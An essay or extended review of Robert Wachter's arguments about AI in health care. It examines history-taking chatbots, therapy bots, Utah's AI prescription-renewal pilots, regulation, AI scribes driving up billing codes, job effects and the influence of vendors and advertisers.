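Wachter's remedy is a chatbot that, like a doctor, asks questions before it offers an opinion. If a patient reports a headache, a doctor asks where it hurts, whether the neck is stiff and whether bright light is painful. There is good reason to take the patient's history first. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 British study in which the history was enough to settle the diagnosis for 66 of 80 outpatients.

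Current models don't reliably ask for missing information. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off the second half of users' messages to see whether models would ask for the rest. In some cases GPT-5.5 answered confidently without asking, and Gemini 3.5 Flash noticed that the message was incomplete but answered anyway.

Chatbots designed to ask questions before answering have done well in early tests. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, found that people rated such a chatbot as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one, even though they sometimes waited several turns for an answer. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two that guided them through preparing for an appointment. Clinicians who reviewed the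 conversations judged the guided versions more comprehensive and about equally safe. Both studies evaluated the conversations, and neither shows that patients made better decisions.

Google has also tested a history-taking AI on real patients, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors watching never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six of them. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

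The decisive trial would repeat the Oxford experiment with a chatbot of this kind. Good questions should fix much of what goes wrong when patients describe their symptoms. They may help less when people get the right advice and ignore it, although "go to the emergency room now" is easier to follow than a list of five possibilities.

Wachter also wants the tool to have the patient's medical history, which raises privacy concerns. HIPAA, the federal law that protects medical records in hospitals, does not cover a record that someone uploads to a consumer chatbot. He told KevinMD that he is not very worried, because the companies have a strong interest in preventing leaks, but that he would not upload anything he wanted to keep from the public. Fowler's collection shows that users can expose themselves without any leak. A chatbot that has the record may also use it badly. According to MacRumors,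 ChatGPT had full access to Fowler's records but kept forgetting his age and sex, and its grade for his heart health varied between an F and a B.

Until better tools arrive, Wachter suggests asking two chatbots and checking whether their answers match, though he admits he can't prove that this helps. If both get the same incomplete story, they may well give the same wrong answer. His safer advice is that anyone with bad chest pain, shortness of breath, confusion or a part of the body that has stopped working should see a doctor at once, whatever the chatbot's answer. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard, told Riddle that the best time to use a chatbot is just before or after seeing a doctor.

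### The doctor-patient relationship

Kevin Pho, the physician who hosts KevinMD, told Wachter that the relationship between doctor and patient is sacred and would be very hard for AI to replicate. Wachter replied that "sacred" is a man-made idea, meant partly to make doctors feel their work is important. He said nobody thought the relationship with a bank teller was sacred, and most people gave it up once a machine was more convenient. He told KFF that the word is "a conversation ender" that excuses doctors from producing evidence.

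Wachter does think the relationship between doctor and patient has value. He wouldn't want a bot to tell him he had cancer, and he admits that he is rooting for the humans. But AI can imitate empathy well enough that he no longer assumes people have a clear advantage, and younger patients may prefer not to spend half an hour in a waiting room. The book's conclusion is firmer than his interviews. Health Populi quotes it as saying that "there will always be a need for a human guide", while in April he told KevinMD that he almost never says never anymore.

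Wachter is right that doctors should have to show what their relationship with patients adds. A study could test this by following patients for a year and recording whether they took their medicines, mentioned embarrassing symptoms and came back when they got worse. Asking people which reply sounds kinder would not be enough.

Part of Pho's case holds even if AI does well on all of that. One of Smith's co-hosts pointed out that a chatbot, unlike a doctor, has no duty to put the patient first. A company can change what its chatbot recommends overnight, and a trial done the year before would not reveal the change. Wachter agreed and said that AI sold directly to patients probably needs some version of the Hippocratic oath, or regulation that holds it accountable.

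### Therapy at $20 a month

Wachter applies the same reasoning to mental health. He told KFF that tens of millions of people get value from talking to a chatbot for about $20 a month, while a therapist in San Francisco costs $300 an hour. At one session a week, the therapist costs about 60 times as much. He added that chatbots occasionally "go off the rails and tell a kid to kill themselves". He called this awful and a matter for regulation and probably lawsuits.

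Whether chatbots do more good than harm depends not only on prices but also on how often each kind of help works, how often it does damage, and what the chatbot's users would otherwise have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of distressed people recover without help, 20% with a chatbot and 50% with a therapist. If 1,000 people start using a chatbot and 100 of them would otherwise have seen a therapist, 30 fewer of those 100 recover, but 90 more recover among the other 900, who would have had no help, so the chatbot does good overall. If 400 would have seen a therapist, 120 fewer of them recover and only 60 more of the others do, so it does harm overall.

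When therapy costs $300 an hour, the first case is probably closer to the truth for adults who pay for themselves. It is less obviously true of a teenager who might have told a parent or a school counsellor. Some evidence also suggests that a chatbot can be better than nothing. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) found that symptoms improved more with a chatbot built for therapy than on a waiting list. But researchers monitored that chatbot, and most people are talking to general ones.

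Suicides need to be counted separately, because no number of mild improvements makes up for one. The known failures are troubling. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health was less likely to offer crisis help to suicidal users who had identified a method than to those who had not, the opposite of what a clinician would do. Therapists also miss suicidal patients, so a fair comparison needs their error rate too. AI companies hold the conversations, so they could supply much of the missing data.

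### Primary care without a doctor

Wachter argues that AI should treat some patients by itself because primary care doctors have too little time. He told Health Populi that, according to one study, a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day just to deliver the recommended preventive care, "if no patient has the temerity to be sick". He concluded that the only solution is to let an AI doctor handle certain things.

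He seems to have misremembered the study. In *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care* (2022), Porter and colleagues estimated that looking after 2,500 patients would take a doctor 26.7 hours a day. Preventive care accounted for 14.1 of those hours, and chronic disease, acute illness, paperwork and messages for the rest. They also estimated that the doctor's share would fall to 9.3 hours if nurses, pharmacists and other staff took on the tasks they could do. So the study supports his view that one doctor can't do everything, but it offers delegating work to other staff as another solution. His best reply would be that those staff are scarce and expensive too.

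He has narrow tasks in mind, such as managing cholesterol or blood pressure, or treating a urinary tract infection. He compares the change to the arrival of nurse practitioners, which doctors resisted and now mostly accept. He also sees two problems. Somebody has to make sure the patient reaches a doctor when the case stops being simple. And a doctor who loses all the easy appointments will face only hard ones, which could make the workday worse.

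### Utah's pilots

Utah is testing the idea. A 2024 state law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for a company while it tries out a product. In January 2026 the office made an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the chatbot can renew 192 drugs, all for chronic conditions.

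According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the patient proves their identity on a website, and the chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

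Supervision is meant to loosen in three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in phase three, doctors check only a random sample. In May, Wachter praised the pilot to KFF as an AI refilling prescriptions "without a physician looking over its shoulder", but the pilot was still in phase one then.

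TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, before approving the rest. So in six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a drug when a doctor would have paused. The 91% agreement rate is well below the 99% that the state had earlier quoted from Doctronic's own data, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Doctors also thought that 31% of the cases the AI passed to a doctor had not needed one, which is a reasonable fault in a new system.

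Wanting a lab result is different from spotting a dangerous error, so the 9% may include little real harm. The 91% is also open to doubt. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. The reviewers also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new symptom, as the Oxford participants often did, the doctor and the AI could agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the patient's health record, which would help with this problem.

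In a letter of 20 April, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that they had learned of it only after it began, and argued that every refill is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect. The state refused the next day, because a doctor was reviewing every decision. That review answers the worry about phase one, but the board members' argument applies mainly to phase three. The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote in June to urge stronger safeguards.

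The board assumes that doctors now use refills to reassess patients carefully. Wachter says that no patient wants to see a doctor for a refill and that doctors generally don't want the visit either. If doctors only glance at many refills today, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement. Utah could find out by having independent doctors review a sample of ordinary refills in the same way.

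*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a newer pilot that goes further, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions since 5 October. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that go on the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

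Both pilots resemble Waymo's supervised miles more closely than AI scribes do, but they involve few patients. If 100 patients pass without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as about 0.6%. That is probably good enough for acne creams but would not be for blood thinners, so a state would be making a mistake if it copied these thresholds for riskier drugs.

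### Regulation

Wachter wants different rules for different uses of AI. He thinks hospitals already have strong reasons to be careful, since they fear lawsuits, care about their reputations and have an ethical duty to patients. He thinks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, should judge AI inside a ventilator or a scanner. But he told KFF that using the agency to regulate decision support is "a square peg and a round hole problem". The FDA can't examine a thousand tools, and a tool that works on its first day may get worse as patients and medical knowledge change. He would prefer standards for how each hospital checks its own tools.

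He expects other AI systems to do much of this checking, because hospitals rarely go back to see whether a fix still works. That plan needs more evidence. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, a panel of three people, two of them independent clinicians, judged 23 of 50 AI answers inappropriate. Four AI judges accepted between 10 and 16 of those 23.

No hospital committee protects patients who use AI tools directly, and Wachter wants rules for those tools. He worries about wrong answers and about advice that a drug company has paid to influence. Current law leaves a large gap. Fowler explains that the FDA does not regulate health "information", and ChatGPT's terms state that it is not for diagnosis or treatment, although people use it for both. According to MacRumors, the FDA said in January 2026 that its job was to "get out of the way as a regulator", but that it would not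 accept products making medical claims without its review.

Some critics are more cautious than Wachter. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models are not yet safe to decide on their own how urgently a new patient needs care, because their good results come from tidy cases written by doctors. Michelle Mello, the Stanford legal scholar, warned in a commentary on the Utah pilot that the contract is unclear about who is responsible for injuries. She also fears that a company could greatly change an approved tool without the same scrutiny. Doctronic's co-founder has already told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he imagines the company's AI ordering tests and analysing the results.

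Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania accepts that AI may prescribe but wants it to earn a licence, as doctors do. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, quotes him as saying that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". The five-member board overseeing the state's refill programme had no doctors, although the state says that medical specialists reviewed the plan before launch. Wachter, a former chair of the American Board of Internal Medicine, also leans towards testing an AI's skill and judgement somewhat as medicine tests a doctor's, though he concedes that medicine is not very good at testing doctors.

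A licensing exam would need to include ordinary people. A regulator who saw only their scores on medical exams would have judged ChatGPT Health and the Oxford chatbots very differently. A rule could require companies to test patient-facing tools on lay users and publish how many of them made the right decision. It would address the best-documented danger and could be adopted without a complete theory of AI regulation.

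Such an exam would not address deepfakes. Wachter's book opens with the head of the Mayo Clinic showing him a video of a Mayo doctor talking warmly to a patient. The real doctor then walked in behind the fake one and waved awkwardly at the camera. Wachter told KFF that he doesn't know how to deal with the misuse of such videos. By his own account, his chapter on regulation reaches much the same conclusion about regulation as a whole.

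## Costs, jobs and who controls the tools

Wachter hopes that AI will eventually make American health care cheaper, and in March 2026 he described to Tradeoffs two ways it might do so. First, AI could take over work that hospitals now hire people to do. He cites estimates that administration accounts for 30% of health costs, and he can imagine AI removing a third of that. This would save about $500 billion of the $5 trillion the country spends each year, minus the price of the AI. Second, AI could steer doctors towards cheaper treatments, for example by pointing out when a $2,000 cancer drug works as well as a $20,000 one.

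Wachter doubted that the savings would reach patients. He said that if an AI scribe saves a doctor a few minutes a day, then because hospital margins are slim, "we probably pocket that" and perhaps add one more patient to the schedule. He was more pessimistic in May, when he told KFF that the early evidence on costs was "not very positive", because every side was using AI to create a better bill, and that care seemed to be getting more expensive. He expects every party, including academic hospitals like his, to use AI to its own financial advantage.

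### How a fuller note becomes a bigger bill

American insurers usually pay for an office visit according to a billing code. For patients a practice already knows, the codes run from 99211 to 99215, and the choice depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. The doctor's note has to support the code. Suppose a doctor renews a patient's blood pressure drug and also reviews her diabetes, but writes down only the blood pressure. The note may support only 99213, even though the visit qualified for 99214. An AI scribe that captured the whole conversation would include both conditions in the note, and the hospital could bill the higher code.

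Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that busy clinicians often leave things out of their notes, so higher bills don't necessarily mean upcoding, which is billing for more than the patient's condition justifies. That distinction matters a great deal in judging whether hospitals are cheating, but less in judging whether AI makes care cheaper, because higher bills add to costs even when they are accurate.

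Replacing fees for each visit with a fixed sum per patient would not necessarily solve the problem. Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run plans for older Americans, already works this way. The government pays a plan more for members with more serious diagnoses on record, so a fuller note raises the insurer's income. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a finding by Medicare's official advisers that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. The association lobbies for hospitals and has an interest in raising this, but it is a good answer to insurers who present upcoding as something only hospitals do.

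### What the billing data show

The most careful study comes from Wachter's own department. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) compared 698 UCSF doctors who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not. Each week, adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units, which Medicare uses to price a doctor's work. UCSF puts the increase at 5.8%, and at Medicare rates it is worth $3,044 a year per doctor. Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims.

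Much of that gain probably came from seeing more patients. Adopters had 0.8 more visits a week, while billing per visit rose by only 0.04 units. Doctors in the study averaged roughly ten visits a week, so higher billing per visit would explain about a quarter of the increase. The added spending on extra visits paid for actual care. But doctors chose whether to use a scribe, and the study could not separate accurate coding from upcoding.

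Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, describes a health system that gained $1,004 per clinician a month, about four times the UCSF figure. Axios' *Future of Health Care* mentions a case study of the scribe company Suki with gains of up to $1,000 a month. Case studies tend to feature a product's most successful customers, so UCSF's result is probably a better guide for an ordinary hospital.

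Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. Scribes can't explain most of this rise, because they spread widely only near the end of the period. The rules for choosing a code also changed in 2021. Trilliant had earlier found that code 99214, the second-highest level for established patients, rose from 38.5% to 45% of visits in doctors' offices between 2018 and 2023, so higher-level billing was already becoming more common beyond these six systems.

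Insurers make the strongest accusations. In March 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimated that about $2.3 billion in spending might be tied to aggressive coding with AI (*New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*). Its best example is anaemia after childbirth, which hospitals recorded more often, but Fortune (2026) reports that the number of blood transfusions, a common treatment, barely changed. An audit of the hospital system with the steepest rise found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria.

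That is good evidence of bad coding at one hospital system but weak evidence about AI, because, as Digital Health Insights notes, the analysis did not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) describes a later insurers' analysis that put the cost at about $942 million over two years. The companies that sell the tools reply that they are correcting years of incomplete records.

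The two sides agree more in private. According to Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates such technology, investors, insurers and hospitals at its January meeting all accepted that scribes were raising billing levels (quoted in Trang, 2026). So Wachter is probably right about the direction, but the amounts are still small. Even ten times the insurers' $2.3 billion would be less than half of 1% of national health spending, and Fortune reports that labour and supplies remain bigger causes of rising costs.

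### An illustration

A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how one tool can save a hospital money and still raise total spending. If UCSF's 100 or so human scribes each work 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour, they cost $6 million a year. Suppose the hospital replaces them with software for 100 doctors. At $2,400 per doctor a year, the midpoint of the $1,200 to $3,600 range in Renard (2026), the software costs $240,000 and the hospital saves $5.76 million a year.

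Now suppose each doctor has 3,000 visits a year and fuller notes move 5% of them up one billing level. Assume that Medicare and other insurers pay $35 more for the higher level, which is within the $10 to $40 gap between neighbouring codes that Trilliant Health uses as an example. Insurers and patients then pay an extra $525,000 for the same 15,000 visits, and the hospital is almost $6.3 million better off in total. The hospital is much cheaper to run, but the payment rules don't pass that saving on to insurers or patients.

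Most doctors never had a human scribe, so the $2,400 software subscription doesn't replace a scribe's wages. The extra billing UCSF measured would cover the subscription and leave only about $640 per doctor. A hospital in that position has a strong reason to bill more, if only to cover the cost of the software.

### Insurers answer with their own AI

Insurers are using AI to audit claims and issue denials, according to HealthLeaders. They can also accept a claim but lower its billing code. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many claims at the top two billing levels by one level unless the records clearly supported the higher code. In the illustration, a rule like that could eliminate the hospital's extra $525,000. It could also underpay a doctor whose patient really was complicated, and the hospital would have to spend money on an appeal.

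Something similar is happening with prior authorization, the approval a doctor must get from an insurer before giving certain treatments. Wachter complains that people spend hours writing these requests and feeding them into fax machines, and AI speeds this up. But Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs* reports the Peterson institute's finding that organisations using AI for prior authorization and billing are reporting more transactions and higher costs. One likely reason is that hospitals can send more requests and contest more refusals when each request takes only a few minutes to write. Insurers then need more software to answer them.

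PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that the insurer UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and that the hospital chain HCA expects to save about $400 million. Both companies could achieve these savings even if premiums keep rising.

No hospital can easily opt out of using scribes. Dai and colleagues warn that if insurers respond to higher billing by cutting their basic rates, a clinic that never bought a scribe would get the lower rates without having had the extra income. Small practices and clinics for poor patients are most at risk. Free scribes, such as one from the doctors' network Doximity, should help a little, though a clinic still needs staff to set them up.

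Better audits could ease this contest. Dai and colleagues propose comparing a random sample of recordings with the signed notes, which would show whether the doctor dealt with the problems on the bill. But some scribes don't keep recordings, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office. Keeping them for a few months would create a privacy risk, but the risk seems worth taking for a small sample of visits with the patient's consent.

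### Is Wachter too gloomy, or not gloomy enough?

Some people expect larger savings than Wachter does. Psychiatric Times' *Can AI Cure Medicine's Ills?* (2026) argues that AI will cut costs by reducing duplicate tests and unnecessary treatment. It cites a fall of almost 75% in the cost per year of healthy life gained from screening for an irregular heartbeat. That would be a large improvement in value for money, but total spending could still rise if hospitals then screened many more people. AJMC reports a warning from the researcher Hannah Neprash that AI may find more polyps and incidental abnormalities on scans, leading to more tests without clear benefit.

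The same *Psychiatric Times* article warns that large AI companies could take increasing control of health care and put profits before patients. Kirkus makes a related complaint that the book skirts politics. Wachter's interviews suggest that he takes these pressures seriously. He told KFF that private equity's growing role worries him, and that AI may optimize for financial results at the expense of patients' health.

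Wachter's advice to begin with notes and paperwork underrates their financial importance. Hospitals use both to get paid, so the medically safest AI tools are among the first to cause disputes over money. A hospital that adopts AI scribes should measure changes in its billing, as well as its doctors' burnout, from the first day.

### Jobs

Clerical workers' jobs are the most exposed to AI. UCSF has already stopped using human scribes, and Wachter told Smith that the hospital would need far fewer than the thousand people in its billing department. He also expects AI to take over much of the work of staff who search charts for quality statistics, and probably much of interpreters' work. He has since added call centre work to these examples.

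Wachter thinks radiologists and pathologists are the doctors most vulnerable to AI, because they compare images with known patterns. He told KevinMD in April that the threat to them was 10 to 15 years away. He expects doctors who mostly diagnose and prescribe to be next, and surgeons later still. He makes a partial exception for colonoscopy, which he thinks someone with much less training could do with an AI-enabled scope. In March he predicted that AI would replace no doctors or nurses in the next five to ten years.

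Wachter is cautious partly because of a famous failed prediction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years have now passed, and Wachter says UCSF cannot hire radiologists fast enough and that its current ones are begging for AI to help with the growing number of scans. This is one hospital's experience, but a San Francisco hospital is the first place to look for signs that Hinton was right.

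Radiologists could still lose work to AI eventually, despite the current shortage. Wachter argues that there would be plenty of work even if AI made doctors 50% more productive. But two radiologists could then do the work of three, so the number of scans would have to grow by half to keep everyone busy. He also imagines a future in which AI reads every scan first and passes perhaps one in ten to a radiologist. Radiologists would then need a lot of new work, such as image-guided procedures.

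Wachter's hope for lower costs is in tension with preserving jobs, because most of what a hospital could save with AI is staff pay. If doctors and nurses keep their jobs, the savings must come mainly from clerical staff, and hospitals and insurers may spend part of those savings on software for their disputes with each other. Wachter acknowledges that cutting costs may require replacing more people, and he expects fierce resistance if it does.

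He also thinks it's reasonable to guess that richer patients will pay extra to see a human while others get a basic service from AI, much as people with complicated taxes hire an accountant. He sees nothing very wrong with this if the medical results are equally good. The best reply came from one of Smith's co-hosts, who said that in medicine the people with the most complex needs often have no money. A basic service that works well for a healthy 30-year-old could fail those patients.

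### Epic and the start-ups

Epic sells the record software that UCSF and many other hospitals use, which gives it a large advantage in selling them AI. Its tools can appear on the screen doctors already use and read the chart directly. A start-up's tool may be better, but the hospital has to connect it to Epic, train people to use it and worry that the company will be gone in two years, and no hospital can do that for a hundred different tools. Wachter told Smith that Oracle, Epic's rival, would have to be "10,000 times better" for a place like UCSF to switch.

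Wachter expects many hospitals to turn on whatever Epic builds, and he worries about one company dominating the field. An integrated tool would save work, since he now has to dictate facts about his patients into OpenEvidence on his phone even though they are already in the record. But a hospital that depends on Epic for everything has little power over the price and is unlikely to find out if another product makes fewer mistakes. Rules that let rival tools read and write to the record on the same terms as Epic's would preserve most of the convenience and let hospitals compare products.

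### Advertising and values

OpenEvidence is free to doctors because advertisers pay for it. Wachter told Smith that ads would feel "creepy" if a hospital built the tool into its record system. He imagined a general recommendation followed by a sponsored result for a very expensive new drug. A doctor can at least discount a labelled advertisement, but would find it much harder to notice if the recommendation itself shifted slightly in a sponsor's favour.

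Even without ads, a hospital's finances could still bias the tool's advice. Wachter points out that a hospital may earn more from one treatment than another, and that one paid a fixed sum per patient has a reason to favour the cheaper treatment. Independent testers could check for this bias by giving the tool the same cases in hospitals with different contracts, or before and after a sponsor signs up, and comparing its advice.

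Even when a tool has no financial interest, its advice depends on value judgements. Wachter's example is an Alzheimer's drug that costs $50,000, slows the disease by three months and may cause a brain bleed. He put the risk of a bleed at 2% in late 2025 and 1% in April 2026. On those figures, treating 100 people would cost $5 million, cause one or two bleeds and delay the disease by a combined 25 years, at $200,000 per year of delay. Better medical data could show whether the risk is 1% or 2%, but deciding whether the drug is worth it would still take a value judgement.

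Someone will still have to decide what the AI recommends, and it could be the technology company, the hospital or the insurer. Wachter worries that technology companies are already making many of these choices. He wants experienced clinicians, and perhaps ethicists, to be involved. Doctors make such judgements now, often without stating them explicitly, and their judgements differ. A widely used AI could apply the same judgement to millions of people.

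For a decision like this one, the tool should set out the benefit, the risk and the price, and leave the recommendation to the doctor and patient. One patient may want three more months of recognising her grandchildren, and another may be more afraid of a bleed. The price is harder to leave to them, because other people pay most of it through premiums and taxes. If an insurer or a public programme decides that $200,000 a year is too much, it should publish that limit instead of building it into the software's medical advice.
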